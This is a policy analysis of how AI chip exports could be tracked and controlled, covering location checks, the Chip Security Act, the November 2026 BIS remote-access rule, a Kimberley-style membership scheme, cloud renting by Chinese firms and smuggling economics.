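
Nvidia also worried that foreign customers would suspect its chips of containing a back door and might turn to Chinese suppliers. The bill's drafters tried to meet this concern. The June text does not direct the department to require kill switches, features that disable chips outside a set area, or physical changes to the hardware. Signal delay also reveals only a rough distance, and none of the data on the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would help exports, since without them BIS must choose between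 broad restrictions and large-scale diversion. This seems right for buyers who currently face restrictions, but it is less persuasive for those who can already buy freely, because they would gain nothing from the new check.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that the location of a chip in Singapore doesn't show whether it is serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, but it is a reason to check users as well as locations, because location checks can still find a server that someone has taken out of the data centre.

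The Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the wording may differ from the June version. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027.

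### Which diversions would the full design catch?

The full design would be best at catching servers that reach a declared site and then leave it, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. The chips would stop checking in, and replicas could not check in for them. The design would also catch a front company that takes delivery and never installs anything, but only once the deadline passes.

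Chips that leave the United States as "adapters" would get past customs without a certificate. The registry could still expose them, because it would list the Texas company as their holder and the chips would soon miss their checks. But this works only if the registry includes chips sold within the exporting country, and the June text of the Chip Security Act excludes chips in the United States.

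In all these cases, "catch" means that investigators learn who lost the chips, not that they are recovered. A chip that never replies gives no clue to where it went. With a 60-day deadline, a smuggler could have the first consignment running in China before anyone noticed. The scheme would more often stop the second, by refusing the buyer another certificate. Investigators say large quantities went through the same few buyers, so this could still prevent a lot of smuggling.

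Other methods of evasion would remain possible but become harder. A dealer could spread orders over many front companies, but each would need a real data centre with enough power, not just a registration. An owner could report working chips as broken, but only a few at a time. Bribing an auditor would no longer be enough if an independent landmark also had to receive the chips' replies. A government could try to extract the chips' keys, but this would hardly be practical for thousands of chips if each took weeks of laboratory work. It would become far easier if one flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips.

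The design would miss chips that were already in non-member states when it began and chips that non-members make themselves. It would also miss a non-member's engineers renting the 800 chips near Kuala Lumpur over the internet, because the chips would still be at the locations recorded on their certificates.

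## Who would have to join, and would members enforce the rules?

The United States and Taiwan could together certify most new AI chips. Tracking the chips afterwards would require many more governments, including some whose companies profit from re-exports. Those governments would have a strong reason to join, because there are few other places to buy advanced chips, but less reason to enforce the rules after joining.

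### The supply chain by country

TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. That figure includes phone processors, and TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, so Taiwan's share of AI chips today may be somewhat different. Several other steps in chip production are about as concentrated.

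| Step | Main locations | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia designs the large majority |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan, with newer plants in the United States | TSMC has about 90% |
| Packaging | Mostly Taiwan | TSMC dominates |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, plus the American company Micron | Three companies |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands | ASML is the only maker |
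| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, the United States, Malaysia | Many companies |
| Re-export | Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and others | Many small dealers |

The smallest group that could certify nearly all advanced chips made outside China is probably the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan makes and packages most of these chips. The United States has the main designers and some of the newer factories, and South Korea has Samsung, one of the few other companies that can make advanced processors. Japan and the Netherlands ship few AI chips, but including them would strengthen the group because they sell machines and materials that a non-member would need to build its own factories. The Netherlands might have to join through the EU, as it does in the Kimberley scheme.

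The Kimberley scheme needed far more members than a chip scheme would because so many countries mine diamonds. Its negotiators represented "practically all international trade" in rough diamonds, according to a recital of the EU regulation included in a document laid before Ireland's parliament. Its 60 members now cover about 99.8% of production. Five governments could achieve similar coverage of AI chips, excluding those made in China.

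Certification would have to begin at the foundry. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. These were reportedly bare processors that Huawei could combine with memory itself, so a scheme covering only finished AI chips would have missed them. US rules already require foundries to be wary of unfamiliar designers, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to clear those designers' orders.

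### Why the producers are not enough

Producers can certify a chip's first journey, but they need officials in the importing country to confirm that it arrived and to watch for it leaving. CSIS names the UAE, Malaysia and Hong Kong as the main hubs for diversion. The November rule singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Adding all of these except Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, to the five producers, along with Mexico for its server factories, makes a group of twelve.

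Even twelve members would be too few, because members could sell only to one another. The Kimberley ban had little effect on most countries because only a limited number cut or trade rough diamonds. But nearly every country has banks, hospitals and universities that might want AI chips, so the scheme would have to admit most of the world or cut off many buyers that have nothing to do with smuggling. Admitting most of the world would be kinder to those buyers and bring in more customers, but it would also let in countries whose customs services have little ability to police the trade.

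### If China stays outside

In this version China is the main target, and the members are mostly countries that already cooperate on security and could set up the scheme fairly quickly. Trager and colleagues expect a club of aligned states to share information more freely and to trust each other's judgement when they can't share it. But they also expect states outside the club to see its standards as less legitimate.

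US licences already restrict China's imports, so the club would mainly try to stop diversion through third countries. But China also makes AI chips, and the Kimberley rule against trade with non-members would stop members from importing them. A government that wanted both American and Chinese chips would have to choose. Malaysia or the UAE might well choose American chips, which are better and more plentiful, but each would lose its bargaining position with Washington. Countries that stayed out could still buy from China, and the ban would hurt them less if China offered chips without inspections.

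China would also object, and might retaliate. When Congress moved to include three chip bills in its defence legislation in July 2026, a Chinese embassy spokesman warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). During its 2025 trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of rare earths, which many high-technology industries need. A government thinking of joining would have to consider whether China might do the same to it.

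### If China is a founding member

If China joined, a third country that refused to join would have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips, because it could buy neither American-designed nor Chinese ones. This version would therefore cost non-members the most. It would also bring Hong Kong's customs officers into the scheme and put Chinese-made chips in the registry.

Trager and colleagues point out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China, share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping smaller actors from using AI to threaten them. A scheme aimed at terrorist groups or a few isolated states could therefore appeal to both the US and Chinese governments.

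China's benefit from joining is much harder to settle. In Trager and colleagues' proposal, a country must be certified to receive exports, but certification does not guarantee them, so the United States could admit China and still refuse it licences. China would then have to open its data centres to checks but would gain few chips. If the United States instead dropped its licence requirement, the scheme would increase the computing power available to China, the country US controls are meant to slow down.

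Taiwan's position would be awkward too. The Kimberley scheme, in which Taiwan is a minor participant, covers it in a footnote. In a chip scheme Taiwan would be the most important exporter, and China would be unlikely to accept certificates that looked like the documents of a sovereign state. The World Trade Organization (WTO) handles this problem by including Taiwan as a separate customs territory under the name Chinese Taipei.

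A government could also use its membership to buy lithography machines, then withdraw and keep the benefit. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer, so members would be wise to restrict sales of chipmaking machines more tightly than sales of chips, even among themselves. China would probably regard this as second-class membership.

### What membership adds to US licences

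The United States already claims legal authority over foreign resellers, but its agents cannot easily search a warehouse in Johor or arrest its owner. A member government can do both in its own territory, and the scheme would require it to make diverting chips a crime under its own law. Such a law would probably have helped the prosecutors in Keelung.

Even a modest customs unit in each importing country would multiply the number of people checking chip shipments. Kit Conklin's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, published by the Atlantic Council, reports that the United States has a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, and that inspections of how buyers use exported goods have historically covered less than 1% of those goods.

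Members would also report their imports so that officials could compare them with exporters' figures, as Kimberley members do. Today the United States can ask for import figures, but foreign governments do not have to collect them by chip.

The United States could seek much of this through bilateral agreements, which would be quicker than founding an organisation. CSIS recommends data-sharing and joint investigations with the main hubs. The advantage of a common scheme is that a dealer who found Malaysia too strict could not move to a neighbour outside it, because that neighbour would not be allowed to receive the chips.

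### One lax member

Members have to accept each other's certificates, but a certificate is reliable only if the issuing member's officials are. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly considered this problem in the Kimberley scheme. Its draft resolution *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2025) states that the scheme "will be credible only if all participants" have suitable laws and effective internal controls.

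The registry described in the previous section would stop a corrupt official from inventing 800 chips that no factory had recorded. But the official could still vouch for an empty data centre, or accept a false report that smuggled chips had broken down. Conklin writes that half the AI chips shipped to Malaysia in May 2025 ended up in China. That share seems very high, and Conklin works for a company that sells supply-chain compliance services, but even a tenth of Malaysia's imports would be a serious leak.

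Whether a government enforces the rules depends partly on what it stands to lose. Suppose dealers in a hub country make $150 million a year from diverting chips, and a one-year suspension would cost its data-centre industry $1.5 billion. The country as a whole gains from not enforcing the rules if the chance of suspension is below 10%. The chance might be much lower than that if suspension required a consensus of members that included the country itself.

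The Kimberley record gives little reason to expect that members will agree to punish each other. According to the EU, Russia's objections have kept the war in Ukraine off the agenda. The 2024 annual meeting ended without an agreed communiqué. Western members use the veto too. Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* reports that the African Diamond Producers Association identified the six members that blocked the new definition in 2025 as Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK.

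Export-control groups have had the same difficulty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes combining a global chip registry with export controls, uses the Wassenaar Arrangement as one of its models. The Arrangement's 42 members coordinate controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block decisions. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several Western members have coordinated new controls outside the group.

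Because a few suppliers control nearly all AI chips, the United States or Taiwan could stop shipments to a lax member without waiting for the others, a remedy that diamond traders lack. Civil aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each country's safety oversight, but the US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States. Airlines want access to the American market, so their governments have a reason to fix the problems.

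The power to cut off a member would also make the scheme look like American export control under another name, which might put off the governments it most needs. As a compromise, a supplier could suspend shipments immediately but would have to publish its evidence and submit to a review in which neither it nor the suspended state could vote.

### An international AI organisation

Trager and colleagues' proposal is the closest published precedent for tying trade to membership. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards for AI regulation and certify states that met them. One version of the standards would require governments to license both companies that train the most powerful models and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips.

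Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those states. Unlike a ban on chip exports alone, the import rule would give the organisation some influence over a country that makes its own chips but wants to sell AI products abroad.

The proposal's most useful idea is to make enforcement a condition of certification. Punishing an offender usually requires several governments to act together, and each would prefer to leave that to the others. If every certified state has already written the trade restrictions into its own law, they apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch and that the departure of a key state could lead others to abandon the stronger rules.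 A chip scheme would be particularly vulnerable to such a departure because it could hardly survive without the United States or Taiwan.

The proposal also covers countries without the staff to run such a system. The organisation would monitor companies for any government that asked, but the government would keep the power to punish violations. A country that imports few AI chips could probably use this service more easily than it could train its own inspectors.

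Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of states with weak controls. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This suggests that economic pressure can get laws passed in many countries, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. Similarly, a chip scheme could easily get good laws passed in most countries while smuggling continues.

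Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime and use their trade policies to draw in the rest. This is more plausible for chips than for most goods because chipmaking is concentrated.

### The January 2025 tiers

The United States briefly tried something similar by itself. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS explained that even sales to approved buyers in allied countries with strong export controls carried some risk of diversion. The Kimberley founders had reached a similar conclusion when they required a certificate for every rough diamond, whatever its origin.

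The rule let eighteen allies buy with few limits, while states under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Most other countries faced a national cap, worth about 50,000 H100s over three years, although approved companies could exceed it. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the eighteen allies. Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India all faced the cap.

BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply with it. After 2026 reports of a draft that would require US approval for foreign purchases, a Commerce Department spokesperson denied that the draft revived the old framework, which they called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal*.

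The rule did not last long enough to show whether tiers reduce diversion. Washington assigned the tiers, and a country in the middle tier had no standard it could meet to guarantee moving up. A membership scheme with published requirements would be easier to defend to a country like Poland. Other governments would still have a reason to hesitate, because they would be passing laws and training inspectors for a scheme whose most important member had reversed its chip policy within months.

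### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, is a more encouraging precedent. From 1990 its parties banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they banned exports to non-members as well. They later extended the import ban to refrigerators and other products that contained the chemicals. Every UN member state has since joined.

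The trade limits probably helped, since a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and its export markets. Countries also had other reasons to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Affordable substitutes for the chemicals also became available, so countries could join without giving up refrigeration. A developing country asked to inspect its data centres might reasonably want similar help with the cost.

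The treaty lets its parties trade with a non-party that they find to be in full compliance, whereas the Kimberley ban has no such exception. For chips, a similar exception could cover Taiwan if China prevented it from joining, or a neutral country that accepted the checks but did not want to join a bloc.

The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' import rule faces much the same difficulty, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a pump whether a foreign company used an uncertified AI model to design it.

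Smuggling also followed the Montreal Protocol's controls. As the chemicals became scarce and expensive in rich countries, dealers began importing them illegally, and in 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports. They had banned trade with non-members years before they had a common system for tracking shipments. Chip smuggling is already happening, so a chip scheme would need tracking from the start.

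### Would trade law allow the ban?

A basic WTO rule requires a government to offer all its trading partners the same conditions, so it can't refuse goods from one member that it accepts from another, as JCK explained in 2003. Another rule forbids most outright bans on imports and exports. The Kimberley ban conflicts with both, so Kimberley members asked for a waiver, which is temporary permission to depart from the rules. WTO members were considering the first waiver in 2003.

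WTO members have renewed the Kimberley waiver several times. The previous term ran until 31 December 2024 (WTO, 2020), and members renewed the waiver only 15 days before that, on 16 December. The new term ends on 31 December 2030, according to the WTO's *Annual Report* for 2025. The EU still relies on the waiver to justify its diamond restrictions (WTO, *European Union #229 (v.4)*, 2024).

A chip scheme that included China might get a waiver in the same way. A scheme aimed at China almost certainly could not, because WTO members in practice grant waivers by consensus, and China, as a member, could block it.

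The alternative is the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main WTO treaty on goods. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including the supply of a military establishment and "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each state may judge for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's use of the exception against Ukraine, but only after deciding that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the US defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because it found no such emergency.

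On this reasoning, members would have a fairly good case for withholding chips from a country whose armed forces might use them against a member or its allies, but a much weaker case against Kenya or Uruguay if either declined to join. The security exception suits a ban on particular states better than the general ban on non-members that the Kimberley model requires.

Trager and colleagues suggest another defence, based on an exception for measures needed to protect life or health. A panel would consider the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributed to it, how much it restricted trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. They think controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they worked. But a Kimberley-style ban would have difficulty with the test of alternatives, because members could instead sell to non-members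 that accepted the same inspections and location checks. An exception like Montreal's would remove much of this objection.

Losing a WTO case would be unlikely to stop the ban quickly. China began a WTO complaint against US chip controls in December 2022, and those controls have continued. WTO members also missed their 2024 deadline for restoring a fully working system for settling disputes. Trade law may matter more when recruiting members, since governments that depend on WTO rules to protect their exports would be reluctant to join a scheme that plainly broke those rules.

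### Costs, lost sales and the industry's case

The checks are cheap. Even the highest estimate for the location servers, given in the last section, is about two dollars per chip. CSIS also counts the cost of audits, compliance staff and incident response plans, which would fall more heavily on a small reseller than on Nvidia. Importing governments would have to pay for inspectors, and some would lose business from dealers who now use their ports.

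The industry's larger worry is that customers will go elsewhere. CSIS argues that buyers may come to see chips with built-in checks as instruments of US policy and prefer suppliers that appear neutral. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because of concerns about US control over its software. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware that officials could unlock, which helped foreign competitors sell their products as more private. China made a similar complaint in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any.

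The argument is persuasive over the long term, because a country that distrusts American chips has a reason to pay for alternatives, but it is weaker for the next few years. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, but any of them that designed a leading AI chip would probably need TSMC to make it, so the chip would carry the same certificate as Nvidia's. A common scheme therefore has an advantage over the Chip Security Act, which would impose checks on American chips and leave competitors free to advertise that theirs had none. Buyers could avoid the certificate only with chips made entirely outside the membership, which for now are mainly Chinese.

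Conklin and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both reply that verification would allow more trade. That would appeal to the five countries that the November 2026 rule put under licensing, but only if Washington promised to relax the licences for members that kept the rules. Without that promise, a hub country would take on the cost of policing the trade and still have to ask permission for each purchase.

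Lost sales would depend mostly on how many countries stayed out. Stopping diversion reduces demand, because smugglers' chips are also bought from Nvidia or a server maker at some point, but while chips are scarce the makers can sell them to other customers. A sudden ban on a large market could do more damage. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use when the United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025. Members could avoid much of this loss by giving countries a year or two to join before the ban took effect, although smugglers and governments that did not intend to join could use that time to stockpile.

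## Could a non-member rent computing instead of importing chips?

A company in a non-member state could rent much of the computing that the trade ban stopped it from importing, without breaking the certificate rules. Chinese companies already rent on a large scale. Members could stop most of the big rentals by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as the United States began to do in November 2026. But they might not want to stop all of them, because they can switch off rented chips, unlike smuggled ones.

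### Training a model on someone else's chips

Suppose the 800 certified chips near Kuala Lumpur belong to a cloud company, and a firm in Shanghai rents all of them for three months. The firm's engineers upload their training data and code, then start the training run from Shanghai. Every few hours the servers save a copy of the partly trained model. At the end the engineers download the finished model, which would fit on a few hard drives, and the cloud company rents the chips to someone else.

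None of this breaks a rule about shipments, because the chips never leave the site named on their certificates.

The Kimberley scheme has a similar gap. It stops covering a diamond once a cutter has polished it. A chip scheme likewise would not cover computing power that a chip's owner sold by the hour. But unlike a polished diamond, which the buyer keeps, a rented chip stays in a member state, where the authorities can reach it.

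US export rules allowed this kind of renting for years. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore lawfully rent a Chinese company chips that the company was barred from importing.

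### Buying through a foreign subsidiary

The rules on buying were stricter. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a state under a US arms embargo, including China. The rest of this section calls these restricted countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement covers subsidiaries operating outside the restricted countries. According to Holland & Knight (2026),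 it also covers companies that are not direct subsidiaries but have an ultimate parent in one of those countries.

After the guidance, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore clearly could not receive AI chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from an independent company there.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, released on 16 November 2026, calls the new control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls". The control covers the supply of chips to data centres, but not the renting of computing.

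Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips abroad now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will give companies from restricted countries a "significant" amount of computing power. BIS decides applications case by case, so this is not a ban. The owner or operator also needs a licence if the data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale.

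"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. If the 800 chips near Kuala Lumpur were H100s, renting all of them to the Shanghai firm would just exceed it. An operator must count data centres that share work over a network as one system.

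There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security.

The rule's other new requirement, the licence for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The exemption for buyers with a US headquarters also covers those with a US parent company, but only if the exporter files reports. This exemption does not seem to cover the limit on renting, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could receive chips without a licence but would probably need one before renting 800 H100s to a Chinese firm.

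Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must also perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS warns that it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the rule |
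| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days end in which data centres already renting above the limit must get a licence or face future export restrictions |

The rule has at least one large gap, because it covers exports to overseas data centres and so appears to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips inside the United States. Four days before BIS released it, senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Congress may act on this itself. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) lists the Remote Access Security Act among the bills still to come.

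### How much do Chinese companies rent, and at what price?

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). This is the best available figure; BIS gave none of its own. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled into China through 2025 at about 660,000, so China may well get more computing by renting than by smuggling.

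The Institute for Progress projected 2.8 million for the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported this on 26 October, three weeks before BIS released the rule, so the projection is probably too high if BIS enforces the limit.

Plenty of computing is available to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available. If Chinese customers rented a million of these, they would use only about a ninth of the pool, which has presumably grown since.

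There seems to be no public record of what Chinese companies pay to rent computing. In 2025 cloud companies commonly advertised H100s at around $2 to $4 an hour. At $3, renting 10,000 of them for 90 days would cost about $65 million, while buying them would cost $310 million. At that rate, the rent on one H100 used continuously would equal its purchase price after about 14 months, though the rent also covers the server, electricity, cooling and repairs. Renting is therefore not especially cheap for a company that needs chips for years, but the company avoids paying a smuggler's margin and risking seizure by customs.

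### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. At the 2025 price, that sum would buy nearly 390,000 H100s, about 500 times the new limit on renting.

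The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion. It requested Nvidia's records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out a check in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

According to EconoTimes, senior Democrats on two House committees have since asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. They set a deadline of 1 December 2026 for the records. The Justice Department's public statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

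A chip certificate could have shown whether any of Megaspeed's chips had left their declared data centre, but not who was using the chips that remained there. Before November 2026, shipping the chips on to China without a licence would have been a crime, while renting them to a Chinese company from Singapore would generally have been legal.

EconoTimes calls Megaspeed a Singapore-based company, but Johnson calls it Chinese. Under the headquarters rule, a seller would have to know which description was right to tell whether it needed a licence.

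### What a membership scheme would have to add

A scheme would first have to make cloud companies identify their large customers, as banks must identify account holders. The exporting authority could make this a condition of the certificate and deny further chips to cloud companies that did not comply. BIS already does something similar for sales to China. According to Pillsbury, the end-user requirements in BIS's January 2026 policy cover the customer checks that a recipient uses to prevent unauthorised remote access.

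The scheme would also need an ownership test. The American test, based on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, is simple, but a Chinese company could avoid it by paying an independent firm in Singapore to rent the chips and pass on the results. Cloud companies would have to ask who owned the customer, who was paying and who would receive the finished model. Resellers would have to pass on the same information about their own customers, or a single reseller could hide dozens of customers.

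Finally, cloud companies would have to report large jobs to a shared office, because no provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere. A firm could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the American limit at every one. In principle, those 7,500 chips could do as much work in four months as 10,000 could in 90 days.

Splitting a training run across data centres would be slow and awkward, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model across several sites is much easier, since each user's request can go to a different one. A limit on each data centre is therefore better at stopping a rival from training a leading model than from serving one to millions of users.

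Members would also have to decide what counts as serving a non-member. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread. But if a cloud company in Frankfurt downloads a freely available Chinese model and runs it for German customers, the Chinese developer gains users but no computing power. A rule on renting would be a poor way to stop Chinese models from spreading like this, and members that wanted to stop it would need a rule about the models themselves.

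### Privacy, cost and feasibility

Customers may object to cloud companies telling governments what they are working on. A high reporting threshold would address much of this objection. Renting 760 H100s at $3 an hour each costs about $20 million a year, so hardly any individuals or small firms would come near a threshold of that size. The report could also be limited to the customer's name and owners, the number of chips and the dates, without any data or code.

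Exceptions based on purpose weaken this reply. To apply the American exception for recommender systems, a cloud company has to find out what its customer is running or take the customer's word for it. A social media company could claim to be training a recommender while using the chips for a chatbot, and the cloud company might have to examine the work closely to tell. A membership scheme would probably be better off without this exception, although some harmless users would then need licences.

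The cost should be modest for large contracts, where the provider already checks that the customer can pay. It could be higher for a company with many sites. Morrison Foerster advises such companies to consider keeping computing for customers from restricted countries separate, which could leave some chips idle. Singapore's government is consulting affected companies about the cost to business, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

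Hidden ownership is the most serious practical problem. Customer checks would fail against some well-funded front companies, as they do in banking. But a front company has to keep deceiving the provider for as long as it rents chips, whereas it would have to deceive a seller only once to buy chips and resell them. The provider can see where the customer logs in from and who pays the bill, and can end the service if either changes.

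Washington may not keep its policy steady enough for other governments to copy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found "mixed signals" in January, when the United States reopened a way for Nvidia to sell H200s to China while Congress was considering limits on renting computing. The November rule came out just as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) predicts a middle path between strict enforcement and bargaining with China.

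### A supply that members can cut off

If members left renting unregulated, a ban aimed at China would probably fail, because a Chinese developer could train its models on rented chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling chips home. A limit like the American one, combined with effective customer checks, would make large training runs much harder to hide.

For other non-members, a limit of 760 H100s per data centre would hardly matter. A hospital or bank in a country that declined to join could rent all the computing it was likely to need. That would avoid much pointless harm, but would also remove much of the pressure on the country's government to join. Members could lower the limit to increase the pressure, but they would then have to check many more customers.

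Licensed renting would give members two advantages over a complete ban. They would know roughly how much computing a non-member was using, and ChinaTalk considers this information worth having even if the United States does not interfere with the cloud companies. They could also cut off the supply within days.

Members' power to cut off rented computing has limits. A developer that loses access during a training run still has the last saved copy of its model and can continue if it finds other chips. It also keeps every model it has already downloaded. A government that expects to be cut off will probably keep its military work on chips at home and spend more on making its own, so the threat would weaken over time, especially if members used it often.

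## How much computing would a non-member lose?

If a chip scheme had run throughout 2026 and stopped three-quarters of smuggling, China would have ended the year with roughly 8% less computing, a delay of about two months. Also cutting off most rented computing would have lengthened the delay to about six months. A small country with no chip industry could lose half its computing or hardly any, depending on whether members let it rent computing. These figures are rough because the true amount of smuggling could easily be half or double the best estimate.

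### Four sources of computing

A non-member gets its computing from four places:

**total computing = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips + rented computing**

A non-member can respond to a trade ban by renting more chips or making more of its own. If members block 100,000 chips and the non-member rents another 60,000, it loses only 40,000.

A percentage loss can be converted into time if one knows how fast computing grows. If a country's computing triples every year, losing two-thirds of it puts the country back where it was a year earlier. In general:

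**delay in years = ln(computing without the scheme ÷ computing with it) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

An 80% cut leaves a country with a fifth of the computing it would otherwise have. If its computing triples each year, the delay is ln(5) ÷ ln(3) years, or about 18 months, where ln is the natural logarithm. If its computing only doubles each year, the delay is about 28 months, because fivefold growth takes longer.

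### What a smuggled chip costs

A buyer of smuggled chips pays the ordinary price, about $31,000 for an H100 in 2025, plus the smuggler's premium. Epoch AI suggests smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One dealer in its list of cases resold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million, a premium of just over 100%, but another made only 28%.

At a 75% premium, the chip costs about $54,000. If one chip in twenty arrives broken or fails early and the maker won't repair it, the price per working chip rises to $57,000. If a working chip lasts four years instead of five, the buyer pays about $14,300 per year of use, compared with $6,200 for a chip bought legally. The failure rate and the shorter life are guesses, but the premium alone accounts for most of the difference.

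A dealer who gets paid on delivery has to recover the cost of seized chips from the ones that arrive, so the premium already includes those losses. Adding them separately would count them twice, unless the buyer pays in advance.

Seizures probably explain little of the premium, most of which probably comes from middlemen, bribes and scarcity. If dealers compete on price and customs officers seize a tenth of their chips, dealers have to recover the cost of 1.11 chips from each one they deliver, which adds 11% to the price. Officers would have to seize a third of all smuggled chips to add 50%, and half to add 100%. Doubling the seizure rate from 10% to 20% would raise the delivered price by only about 12%. A scheme could raise it much more by leaving dealers with fewer chips to sell.

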